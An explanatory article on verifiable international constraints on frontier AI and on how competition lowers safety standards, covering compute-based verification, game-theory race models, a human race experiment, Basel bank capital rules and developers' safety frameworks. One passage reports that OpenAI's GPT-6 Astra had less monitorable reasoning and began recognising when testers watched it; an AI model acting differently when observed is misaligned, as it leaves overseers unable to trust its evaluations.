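# Verifiable international safety constraints on AI and the race to the bottom

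## What a verifiable safety constraint on AI is

A safety constraint on AI is a rule that limits how people build, test or use an AI system to reduce harm. It is verifiable if other parties can gather enough evidence to judge whether those who accepted the rule are following it. Most proposals for such rules concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The companies that build these models compete with one another, as do the states where they work. This competition can become a race to the bottom, in which each competitor lowers its safety standards because it expects the others to, and all end up worse off than if all had kept them.

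An agreement between the competitors could in principle prevent a race to the bottom, but a state that suspects its rivals of cheating has little reason to hold back alone. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that, for some risks, a state that takes care by itself weakens its own AI industry and still faces the same hazards from everyone else's systems.

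### How developers train, test and deploy a frontier model

A frontier model is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets these weights. The developer feeds the model text, computer code and images, has it predict the missing or next piece, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, repeating this an enormous number of times. A second phase uses narrower material, such as worked examples, human ratings of answers, and programming or mathematics problems that software can mark. The result is a file of weights. Running that file to answer a question or carry out a task is called inference.

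Training and inference both consume compute, the processing that AI chips do. The usual count is in FLOP, single arithmetic operations.

Developers test a model during training and again before release. Some tests measure what the model can do, such as whether it can find exploitable flaws in software or help a novice make a biological weapon. Others measure whether its safeguards hold, such as whether it refuses dangerous requests. After a bad result, the developer can retrain the model, add filters, limit who can use it, or withhold it.

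Deployment means putting a model to use, either publicly or inside the company that made it. A company can use an untested model for its own research long before any customer sees it, and an outsider who examines only public products would miss this. A developer can end a deployment by switching off a model that runs on its own servers, but it has no practical way to recall copies of an open-weight model, one whose files anyone can download and run.

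### Why large chip clusters are the visible part

Anyone can copy data or an algorithm in secret, and a file of weights fits on a few storage drives, but chips are easier to monitor. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists who advise the United Nations, gives several reasons to build verification around compute: frontier AI requires it, large clusters of chips are hard to hide, outsiders can measure it, and few companies have enough of it. The supply of chips is even more concentrated, since one manufacturer, TSMC of Taiwan, makes roughly 90% of the most advanced AI chips.

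Some arithmetic shows why size and time give a large training run away. The compute in a run is the number of chips, times the operations each can perform per second, times the fraction of that capacity which does useful work, times the duration:

C = N × r × u × t

A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs about 2.9 million chip-days on chips that can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and achieve 40% of that in practice. (These are round figures for illustration.) A developer with 30,000 chips finishes in a little over three months, while a developer with 3,000 chips needs more than two and a half years, by which time the model would hardly be at the frontier. A competitive run therefore needs a big cluster, with its own buildings, power supply and cooling. Baker and colleagues accordingly define large-scale AI activity as the use of thousands of high-end chips over multiple months, and note that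 frontier development was already approaching hundreds of thousands of chips in early 2025.

A satellite image can show that a data center exists and roughly how much power reaches it, but not whether the chips inside are training a new model, running an old one or simulating the weather. Harack, Trager and colleagues therefore find, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, that outside observation is of limited use for rules about computation, and that the observed state has to help demonstrate what its chips do. They also plan for the possibility that large clusters will become a weaker clue, because developers may learn to train across many smaller sites with little loss of efficiency, and better algorithms may extract much more capability from the same compute.

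Another gap is that training needs the most conspicuous concentration of chips, whereas many of the harms come from use. Serving a model to millions of people also takes many chips, but a small group can run a finished model on relatively few, and Baker and colleagues concede that such small deployments may also be dangerous.

### Promise, evidence, judgement and consequence

Discussions of AI agreements often confuse four things: the promise, the evidence that a party keeps it, the judgement on that evidence, and the consequence of a breach. An arrangement can have any one of these without the others.

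Suppose two states, A and B, agree that neither will allow the deployment of any model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP until it passes an agreed test. The test measures how much the model would help someone obtain a weapon of mass destruction. Baker and colleagues use a similar test as an illustration.

The promise is the text that A and B sign. Most of the work in drafting it is defining the terms. The text has to specify whether the 10²⁶ figure includes the second phase of training, whether a company's use of the model in its own research counts as deployment, what score is a pass, and whether a model needs a new test after its developer modifies it. If these questions are left open, both states can believe they are complying while doing quite different things. Even if the text is precise, the two states might follow it exactly and be no safer. Baker and colleagues say explicitly that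 proof of compliance with a technical rule does not show that the rule addresses the danger that prompted it.

Evidence usually begins with a declaration. State A reports to the verifier that one of its companies trained a model with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP at a named site, and that the model passed the test in March. This is declared activity, and State B will want assurance that the company trained the model as described and deployed the same model that passed, and that the test result is genuine. Undeclared activity is whatever A does without reporting it. B needs to know that A isn't using spare capacity at its known data centers for other work, and that it has no hidden data centers. Verifying declared activity doesn't rule out undeclared activity, because A could submit every declared model to a flawless examination and still deploy another that it never reported.

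Some of B's evidence comes from national technical means, such as satellites, which a state uses to observe another from outside. The rest requires A's cooperation, and the terms of access matter because AI companies guard their weights and algorithms closely. Under managed access, the host of an inspection may shield agreed secrets but must still show whether it is complying. A challenge inspection takes place at short notice after another party alleges a breach. Evidence can also come from staff who report violations and perhaps from devices attached to the chips, though engineers have yet to build or stress-test many of these devices. Harack and colleagues rate the regulation of data-center computing as not verifiable if states attempted it today, but as verifiable after five years of serious effort, which is a forecast about both engineering and politics. The UN Scientific Advisory Board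 reports no consensus among experts on whether verification hardware good enough for use between states is feasible.

Suppose one of A's data centers has drawn 8% more electricity over the spring than its declared work would explain, and A's officials blame a faulty cooling system. Both states accept the meter reading but disagree about the cause, which might be a real fault, careless bookkeeping, or part of a hidden training run. A and B should agree beforehand on who decides and how strong the evidence must be. If the standard is too low, B will accuse A over ordinary equipment faults, but a high standard lets A hide a good deal of undeclared work within the margin of error. They should also agree on how to treat a refusal to answer. Baker and colleagues note that in nuclear inspections, the other parties can presume that an uncooperative state is hiding a violation, and an agreement can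 make the refusal itself a breach.

In this field, verification covers both gathering evidence and judging it. Enforcement, the response to a breach, is separate and may fall to a different body. The International Atomic Energy Agency, the inspectorate for civilian nuclear material, verifies compliance and refers apparent violations to states, mainly through a report to the UN Security Council. In the example, B might suspend its own obligations, restrict trade in chips, or demand that A withdraw the untested model. Whether any of this deters A depends partly on breakout time, the time a party that starts to cheat needs to gain an advantage the others cannot undo. If an untested model would give A such an advantage in two months, and inspectors and diplomats need six to reach a finding, even an accurate finding will come too late.

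Hardware that blocks forbidden computations would combine detection and enforcement in a single device, which is useful when breakout time is short. It also gives a great deal of power to whoever controls the device, and Baker and colleagues suggest that any such action should require approval from several parties.

### Commitments by companies and commitments by states

Who makes the promise matters as much as what it contains. In the example, two states made the promise, but most of the developers it concerns are private companies. Companies also make their own promises.

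Rival AI developers can make safety commitments to one another or announce matching policies in public, and many have voluntarily declared safety protocols. These commitments are quick to make, and the people who write them know the technology better than diplomats do. Evidence of compliance can be quite good if the companies admit an embedded evaluator, an outside tester with continuing access inside an AI company while a model is being developed. But the penalties for breaking these commitments tend to be weak. A company that does so loses some reputation and, if there was a contract, perhaps a lawsuit. Competitors who jointly agree to delay their products may also face action from competition authorities.

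A company's commitment to its government can be voluntary or legally binding. The White House Accord of September 2026 is voluntary. In *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, Mascellino (2026) reported that six firms signed up to internal controls, audits and board oversight. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the signatories met administration officials in December, agreed to hire an external auditor for model safety by December 31, and said they would aim to have an independent committee of the board review compliance by January 31, 2027. The accord therefore contains a promise and some provision for evidence, but the auditor works for the company, the committee reviewing compliance belongs to the company's own board, and a voluntary accord carries no legal penalty. The White House was considering whether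 to turn the accord into binding regulation, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

A government can also ask to see a model before others do. Under the executive order on AI that President Trump signed in June 2026, federal officials can have access to a covered model for up to 30 days before its developer shares it with any other trusted partner. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a Washington lobbying firm, reports that a rejected draft had allowed up to 90 days and that some in the industry had pushed for 14. This early-access provision is the closest domestic counterpart to the rule in the example. It gives a government evidence about a model, but A and B would also need a pass mark and the power to stop the release of a model that falls short of it.

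States can commit to one another by treaty, but the obligations bind only the states that are parties. When state A signs a treaty with state B, A's AI companies acquire no new duties towards B. A must create those duties under its own law, with a statute or licensing scheme that requires developers on its territory to declare large training runs, submit models for testing and admit inspectors, or face a penalty. In some countries, courts can apply certain treaties without a further statute, but even then the treaty has force against a company only through the national legal system. If a company in A deploys an untested model, B's complaint is against A. A cannot defend itself by saying that its parliament never passed the necessary law, because the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties bars states from using domestic law to justify failing to perform a treaty.

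A government that relies on voluntary commitments from its companies cannot be sure of delivering what it promises in an international agreement, since a company may withdraw. A national law may not reach far enough either. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that developers can rent data-center capacity in other jurisdictions, so the law would have to cover the country's companies there, or the other country would have to accept the same rule.

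As of December 2026, the United States and China have no agreement in force that limits frontier AI and includes verification. The two governments have agreed on a dialogue about AI risks and an alert channel for serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). They have also agreed on human involvement in major military decisions, but TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither has publicly explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

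## How competition can lower safety standards

A developer may hurry when it has rivals, even if it would take its time alone. How much it hurries depends on what the winner gains and who suffers if something goes wrong. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose outcomes depend on other people's choices, lets us state these conditions exactly. The models here illustrate how competition can have this effect, but they don't measure the AI industry.

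### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

Suppose states A and B can each race to build a very powerful AI system or hold back. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), a forum post by a philosophy teacher, offers a convenient set of payoffs. If the winner of the race keeps control of its system, it gains W and the other side loses W. With probability q, the winner loses control, and both sides lose H instead. A side that races alone is certain to win, and if both race, each has an even chance. If both hold back, both score zero.

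If B holds back, A can do the same and get 0, or race and get (1 − q)W − qH. Racing is therefore the better choice when

q < W / (W + H)

If a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10%. Taking W = 10 and H = 90, here are the payoffs when the chance of disaster is 5%, with A's payoff first in each cell:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 0, 0 | −14, 5 |
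| A races | 5, −14 | −4.5, −4.5 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. A does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so both race and each gets −4.5 when each could have had 0. Both racing is the only equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices where neither side can gain by changing its own choice alone.

With the same stakes and a 20% chance of disaster, the game changes:

| | B holds back | B races |
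|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 0, 0 | −26, −10 |
| A races | −10, −26 | −18, −18 |

Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag together but may each run off after a rabbit. Each side prefers to hold back if the other does, and to race if the other races. Both holding back and both racing are therefore equilibria, but both sides would prefer that nobody races.

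The incentive to race depends heavily on who bears the harm. In these tables, the racer suffers the disaster along with everyone else. If the damage fell only on outsiders, the qH term would drop out of A's calculation, and A would gain by racing alone unless disaster were certain. A system that escaped all control would harm its makers too, but a model that helped a stranger build a weapon might do its developer little harm.

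The value of first place also matters. Hunter Ash, one of the people the post replies to, had argued that deterrence fails unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%". That is about right for someone who thinks winning is as good as disaster is bad (W = H), which puts the threshold at 50%. The threshold is much lower for someone who thinks human extinction is far worse than victory is good.

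The paper correctly concludes that a treaty in a stag hunt needs no enforcement once each side is sure the other will comply, but being sure is a lot to ask. A does better by holding back only if it thinks the probability that B will also hold back is above (1 − q)W / qH, where q is the chance of disaster. That threshold is 44% when q is 20%, and 81% when q is 12%, which is barely high enough for the game to be a stag hunt. The paper is also right that the penalty for losing doesn't affect whether the game is a stag hunt, but it does affect how confident A needs to be. Raising the penalty from 10 to 20 raises the threshold at q = 20% from 44% to 55%, so fear of coming second can still wreck an agreement that both sides would prefer.

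A and B may also disagree about q. If A's leaders put it at 5%, they will race regardless of what B does. B's leaders may put it at 20%, but they will race too once they realise what A's leaders think. Which game the governments are in therefore depends on what they believe q to be, rather than its true value.

Both sides in this model can choose to build nothing. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, instead assumes that one of two countries will certainly build artificial general intelligence, AI that can substitute for human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. Each country chooses between a baseline programme and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. The country that finishes second still gains something as the technology spreads. The report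 finds that countries are more likely to accelerate when the advantage of finishing first exceeds the perceived risks of haste. When the risks are greater, countries may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. Restraint is less attractive here than in the tables because somebody will build the system anyway, so a country that slows down avoids only the extra danger that comes from haste.

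*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also written for RAND, starts from a one-shot prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. In that game, cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but the equilibrium is mutual sabotage.

### A leader, a follower and the care they take

Developers usually decide how much care to take, rather than whether to race or stop. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this decision. Each team has a fixed capability c and picks a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, c − s, builds its AI first, so taking more care slows a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, a disaster is worth 0 to everyone, and a rival's success is worth 1 − e. The number e, called enmity,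 measures how much a team minds losing, from 0 if it doesn't care who wins to 1 if it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, and let the leader be ahead by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake by setting its own safety just below s − D. It then wins the race, and its expected payoff is about s − D. If it stays behind, the leader's project succeeds with probability s, and this is worth (1 − e)s to the follower. The follower is indifferent when

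s − D = (1 − e)s

which gives s = D/e. If the leader takes more care than this, the follower has a reason to overtake, and if it takes less, it runs a risk for nothing. So the leader settles at D/e, or at full safety if D is at least as large as e. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula.

Suppose that D = 0.3 and e = 1. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.6, the follower could drop to 0.3 and exchange a worthless second place for a 30% chance of success. To prevent this, the leader has to drop to 0.3 itself, where the follower could pass it only by abandoning every precaution. The risk of disaster is then 70%. With e = 0.5, the leader can stop at 0.6, and the risk is 40%. The follower could still win by dropping to 0.3, but it would gain nothing, because second place is already worth 0.3 to it, half the value of a project with a 60% chance of success. In both cases the more capable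 team wins the race, but only by taking less care than it would have without a rival.

For larger races, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a number μ. When μ is large, skill counts for more than haste. They compare three situations: no team knows any capability, even its own; each team knows only its own; or every team knows everyone's. Their formulas give these probabilities of disaster when μ = 2:

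| Teams | Enmity e | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

More teams usually mean more danger. The exception is when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when it has many competitors.

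Ignorance is always the safest of the three information conditions in this model, because a team that cannot tell whether it is in a close race has less reason to cut its precautions. Whether private or full information is more dangerous depends on the model's parameters, and full information can be the safer of the two when μ and e are both low.

In the model, the dangerous information is about who is ahead, and the teams have no way to make or check an agreement. An inspector who confirms that B ran its safety tests provides a different kind of information, so the model is not an argument against verification. But an inspection may reveal both kinds. If A and B open their laboratories to each other without also limiting what they may do, they could each learn that the race is close and cut their precautions further. Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy can also get in the way of the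 trust that an agreement needs.

### The prize and the shared hazard

The teams in that model hurry because they want to win. Developers may also hurry because some of the danger they create falls on others. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to separate these two pressures and estimate the size of each.

In Gan's model, three AI companies each decide what share of their compute to spend on making their AI more capable. The race begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. A company that moves more slowly reaches each stage with more safety knowledge. Finishing earlier improves a company's odds of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any company destroys the stakes of all three.

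Gan then asks how much an extra month of delay must reduce the cumulative hazard before a company will accept it. The answer for a racing company is

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where N is the number of companies, r is the monthly discount rate (the cost of waiting), π is the prize's share of the industry's value, and κ is how strongly a head start improves a company's odds. With Gan's numbers this comes to 8.3% a month. Ordinary impatience accounts for 0.25 points. Another 0.50 come from the fact that each company counts only a third of the hazard its own speed adds, which economists call an externality. The contest for the prize supplies the remaining 7.5. If one rule set the same pace for all three companies, the prize would no longer reward speed and the industry would count the whole hazard, so the figure would be 0.25%.

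The racing companies finish in 18 months with a 75% probability of catastrophe. Under the common rule, they take 69 months and the probability is 6%. Removing only the contest lowers the probability to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap. If the companies first come to count the full hazard they create, the probability falls to 33%, and removing the contest then closes only the remaining 39% of the gap. Averaged over the two orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the gap. When Gan assumes a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed instead of 75%, that average falls to 44%, and the companies' failure to count the full hazard accounts for more of the gap than the contest does.

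These sizes depend heavily on the inputs. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He then assumed that racing companies devote half their compute to capability research, and set the strength of the contest to match. The 7.5 points are therefore what remained after accounting for the other two pressures, and nobody has observed them. The calculation shows only that, on these assumptions, impatience and the externality are far too weak to explain such a fast race.

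Two of Gan's other results matter for designing an agreement. If only one company slows to the common pace, its rivals cut capability research only from 50% to 35% of their compute, and the probability of catastrophe falls to 57%, which is 27% of the benefit of a rule that binds everyone. If a rule makes every company use 25% of its compute for safety instead of 5% but doesn't limit their speed, they raise capability research from 50% to 75%. The risk then falls to 54%, whereas the same share for safety at a common pace would lower it to 4%. Gan applies this second result to the White House Accord, which provides for safety audits but doesn't limit how fast the signatories develop AI.

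A 75% chance of catastrophe fails to deter these companies, although a 20% chance was enough to make the game between A and B a stag hunt. The main reason is that a company in Gan's model loses only its own commercial stake in a catastrophe, and deaths outside the company don't count as a loss to it. A company can also speed up a little at a time, adding a small amount of hazard for a slightly better chance at the prize. Even if all three start from the common pace, each gains by speeding up, so their position is closer to a prisoner's dilemma.

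### When a safety rule helps and when it harms

Whether haste harms competitors as a group depends on the conditions of the race. *To Regulate or Not* (Han, Moniz Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models a population of developers who tend to copy whichever strategy is doing well. When a developer can reach a dominant position soon, those who ignore precautions win, and under some conditions everyone would have been better off if all had been careful. Regulation helps in those cases. Under other conditions, what is best for each developer is also best for the group, so regulation is unnecessary. In longer races, Han and colleagues also found cases in which society benefits from more risk-taking and a rule that enforces caution does harm.

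*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which pairs of people played rival technology companies. In each round, a player chooses Safe, which moves the company forward one step, or Unsafe, which moves it 1.5 steps. Two Safe players earn 1 point each, and two Unsafe players earn 2 each. If they choose differently, the Unsafe player earns 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. From the fifth round on, each round has a 20% chance of being the last, so the race lasts nine rounds on average. Whoever is ahead at the end wins 100 points, and tied players get 50 each. But a winner may suffer a setback and lose everything. The probability of a setback is the share of rounds in which that player chose Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum that the experimenters set at 10%, 60% or 90%.

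Over nine rounds, two players who always choose Safe finish with 59 points each. Two who always choose Unsafe can expect about 61 each if the maximum risk is 10%, but only 27 if it is 60%. Compared with both playing Unsafe, a rule that made both play Safe would therefore lower their expected scores by about 2 points at 10% and more than double them at 60%. These scores cover only the two players, so if a setback also injured bystanders, the rule might be worth having even at 10%.

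*Voluntary Safety Commitments Provide an Escape from Over-Regulation in AI Development* (2022), by Han and colleagues, proposes a way to avoid punishing all risk-taking. Developers may choose whether to pledge safe conduct, and only those who break a pledge face a penalty.

### What people did in the race

For a study published in July 2026, Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people online, 340 of whom completed the experiment. Their main analysis covers 2,888 decisions that 338 people made from the second round onward. Participants chose Unsafe 64.0% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, 55.8% when it was 60%, and 56.4% when it was 90%.

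Before collecting data, the experimenters registered two main predictions: that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, and that people's attitudes to risk would influence how often they chose Unsafe. The results supported neither prediction. The experimenters added the 10% condition later. Its higher rate of Unsafe play is statistically significant in a simple comparison, but not in regressions that control for age, sex, nationality and attitudes to risk.

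The maximum risk may have made so little difference partly because, under the game's rules, a single Unsafe choice is enough to win the whole prize against an opponent who always plays Safe. In a nine-round race with a 90% maximum risk, that choice brings a 10% chance of a setback but raises the player's expected score from 59 points to about 99.

In one of the experimenters' regressions, the odds that a participant chose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if their opponent had chosen it in the previous round. This looks like retaliation or self-defence, though pairs in which both players preferred to move fast from the start would produce some of the same pattern. When the experimenters gave each pair its own baseline, the association was weaker and narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057).

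The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After rounds in which both players chose Safe, players were more likely to switch to Unsafe the further behind they were. The p-value is 0.048 if the analysis accounts for each person's opening move and 0.113 if it does not. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect is slightly in the opposite direction. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that these analyses were exploratory. They also kept the competition constant, so the experiment cannot show how often the same people would have chosen Unsafe without a rival.

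In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues, a group that includes both experimenters, reran the race with language models as players. In the first five rounds, the share of Unsafe choices ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, compared with 56% for the human participants. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano with no personality in its instructions chose Unsafe more often when it was last (33%) than when it was leading (20%). When the instructions described a bold risk-taker, it instead chose Unsafe more often when leading (63%) than when last (50%).

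Such players may not understand the race. Pham and colleagues audited another model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the next state of the game in only 22% of attempts. They therefore warn against treating the players' actions as evidence of strategy or of concern for safety. The same caution applies to using simulated companies to forecast how an AI agreement would work.

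### When competition does not lower safety

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a large lead removes the pressure to skip precautions. Once the lead (D) is as large as the rivals' enmity toward each other (e), the leader can take every precaution and still win, so greater enmity requires a larger lead. The leader also has to know that it has this lead, and use it to take precautions instead of getting further ahead.

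Liability works by making whoever causes harm pay for it. In the earlier case where a disaster hurts only outsiders, with a prize of 10 and a 5% chance of disaster, a developer that races alone will be deterred only if it expects to pay more than 190 after a disaster, or 19 times the prize. Few companies could pay that much, and a company that would go bankrupt first has no reason to worry about the amount it couldn't pay. This is an argument for penalties that apply earlier, for example when a company skips a required test. Such penalties can be small enough to collect, and inspectors can look for breaches before anyone is hurt.

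Competition lowers safety less when buyers can judge how safe a product is and will pay for safety. In the leader-and-follower model, care slows a team down and brings nothing in return. Suppose instead that customers' preference for safe products makes up for a fraction v of the lost speed. The leader's safety level then becomes D / (e(1 − v)). With D = 0.3, e = 1 and v = 0.5, it rises from 0.3 to 0.6, and the risk of disaster falls from 70% to 40%. If v reaches 1, care no longer slows the leader down. But buyers mostly pay to avoid harm to themselves. A bank has good reason to ask whether an AI agent will leak its customers' account details, but much less reason to ask whether the same model could help a stranger make a pathogen.

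Finally, the shared hazard may be large enough to deter everyone, as in the stag hunt. Gan describes a related model by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in which two firms advance under a common risk of disaster and can go on racing indefinitely only if that risk is low. Hidden capabilities make it harder for these firms to sustain a slower pace, whereas in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, ignorance about capabilities made teams more careful. This is probably because Armstrong's teams are not holding back together, while firms that are need to know that neither has secretly pulled ahead. Secrecy that reduces the danger of a race without an agreement can therefore undermine an agreement once one exists.

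## Whether AI safety standards are being lowered

Competitors are in a race to the bottom when they lower their safety standards because of one another and all would have been better off if all had kept them. A company may cut its safety testing for other reasons. It may have found a quicker test that works just as well, or its managers may care so little about safety that they would have cut the testing even without rivals. Published documents can often show whether a standard fell, but the cause is harder to establish because it depends on what a company would have done without rivals.

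Standards can also fall while the written rules stay the same. If models become more capable and developers keep testing them in the same way, the tests cover less of what could go wrong. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. In one of the company's internal benchmarks, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, the share of misaligned outcomes fell to 3.4%, from 18.8% for an earlier model. But Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor, and the model began to recognise when testers were watching it. The same amount of testing may therefore reveal less about Astra than about its predecessor, even though Astra did better on the benchmark.

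### Signs to measure

| Sign | What to measure | Another possible explanation | Evidence that rivals are the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less time for testing | Days between a finished model and its release, and how much access testers had | Automated tests are faster, or the update is small | Testing shrinks when a rival is about to release, and users find more faults afterwards |
| A clause tying safeguards to those of rivals | Its conditions, and whether the company has used it | The company thinks its own restraint no longer reduces the total risk | The company lowers its safeguards soon after a rival does |
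| A withdrawn promise | The old and new texts, and what the company did next | Nobody could measure what the promise required | The company restores the promise once rivals accept the same one |
| A delayed law | The old and new dates, and who asked for the delay | Inspectors and technical standards aren't ready | Legislators cite foreign competitors, and delay again once the standards are ready |

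The best evidence that competition is holding a standard down would be a rise in that standard after a common rule binds all the competitors. If the standard stays low, the cause is probably something else. AI has no such rule yet, but banking does.

### Bank capital and car exhausts

A bank's capital is the part of its funding that belongs to its owners, and it absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers have to. Holding little capital is dangerous, but it raises the owners' return. If a bank earns $1 a year after costs on every $100 it lends, its owners make 10% when they put up $10 of the $100 and 20% when they put up $5. A bank with little capital can therefore charge less for its loans and still satisfy its owners.

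In the 1980s, American banks complained that Japanese banks were doing this, and that they would lose business to foreign banks if the United States alone adopted a stricter rule. American regulators tightened their rules anyway, setting a uniform minimum capital requirement in 1985, three years before any international accord. Large American banks' capital had been falling before that, but government deposit insurance had also weakened their reasons to hold it. The competitive pressure before 1988 was therefore real, but regulators were able to resist it.

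In 1988 the Basel Committee, a group of bank supervisors from the main financial centres, agreed that by the end of 1992 internationally active banks should hold capital worth at least 8% of their risk-weighted assets. A working group of the committee led by Patricia Jackson reported in *Capital Requirements and Bank Behaviour* (1999) that the average ratio at major banks in the Group of Ten countries rose from 9.3% in 1988 to 11.2% in 1996. Such a rise would be expected if competition had been holding capital down, although the group could not cleanly separate the accord's effect from pressure from investors. The ratio also overstated the gain in safety, because the accord gave nearly all business loans the same weight, so a bank could switch to riskier borrowers without raising more capital.

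Some political scientists doubt that the Basel Accord was mainly meant to solve a shared problem. Oatley and Nabors argued in *Redistributive Cooperation* (1998) that American politicians wanted to satisfy voters who demanded tighter rules without putting American banks at a disadvantage, and did so by shifting part of the cost onto Japanese banks. A government or company that asks for a common standard may be trying to escape a race to the bottom, burden its rivals, or both.

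Strict rules can also spread without an agreement. The political scientist David Vogel called this the California effect in *Trading Up* (1995). California set tighter limits on car exhaust than the rest of the United States, and Congress later let other states adopt them and moved the national limits towards them. German carmakers that already built cleaner cars for the American market then supported stricter limits in Europe. The effect depends on the market being too valuable to abandon and on one strict design being cheaper to produce than two different ones. It also works best for rules about the product, because California can keep a dirty car off its roads but has much less power over smoke from the factory that made it.

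For AI, this suggests that rules about released models should spread more easily than rules about training or a company's internal use. A developer that wants Californian customers must meet California's rules for the product it sells them, but it could still train the model, or use it for its own research, somewhere with weaker rules.

### Testing time and the clause about rivals

Most leading AI developers publish a safety framework, which lists the capabilities that would make a model dangerous and the safeguards the company will apply when a model has them. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework, and its strictest level is Critical. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach that level for cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding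 each step, so the framework required stronger safeguards.

Most of the evidence on testing time is from 2025. In *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025), the Financial Times reported that some testers had only days to examine OpenAI's latest models, whereas testers of GPT-4 had six months. OpenAI attributed the change to more efficient, automated tests. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, published the same month, explains that the company could now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and needed tests that kept up with this "faster cadence". OpenAI also promised to continue expert-led examinations. This explanation is plausible for small updates, but OpenAI chooses its release schedule, and competition may be why it is so fast. The length of testing alone can't show whether the cause is more efficient tests or competition. A better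 measure would be how many serious faults testers missed, but companies rarely publish that.

In the same document, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Before doing so, OpenAI would confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

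If three developers adopt this clause and a fourth releases a model with weak safeguards, each of the three may then lower its own safeguards, as long as they stay somewhat stronger than the fourth's. The least careful developer would therefore determine how far the others could lower theirs. The condition about overall risk is also easier to meet than it sounds, because once one company offers a dangerous capability, a second source may add little risk, even if everyone would have preferred that neither company offer it.

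The clause permits OpenAI to adjust its safeguards, but it is not evidence that OpenAI has lowered them. It shows that OpenAI expected a rival might cut safeguards and wanted room to respond. The clause also requires OpenAI to acknowledge any adjustment publicly, which is useful to outsiders because, if OpenAI follows the clause, they will learn of both the adjustment and the reason for it.

### Anthropic's withdrawn promise

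Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic's old Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) defined levels of capability, set the safety and security measures that each level required, and committed Anthropic to pause development if it couldn't meet them. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped that commitment. Transformer reported in *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

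Anthropic was open about the role of its rivals. One executive said that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. In a statement quoted in Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*, the company blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) includes an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

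The new policy also warns that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, according to Mentat's blog post *The pause Anthropic deleted* (2026). This doesn't follow from competition alone. In Gan's model, a single company that slowed down still made catastrophe less likely. A lone pause does harm only if the careful company, by falling behind, loses something that matters for safety, such as its influence over laws or other companies' behavior. That may be true of Anthropic, but any leading company would find it convenient to believe.

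Competition is only part of the explanation. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) said it had learned about the policy's benefits and shortcomings over more than two years. The new version weakens Anthropic's promise to stop but extends its duties to disclose, with published risk reports, a safety roadmap and external review. In the commentary *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi judged that a newspaper had oversimplified the change, but was not wrong, in describing it as a response to competitive pressure.

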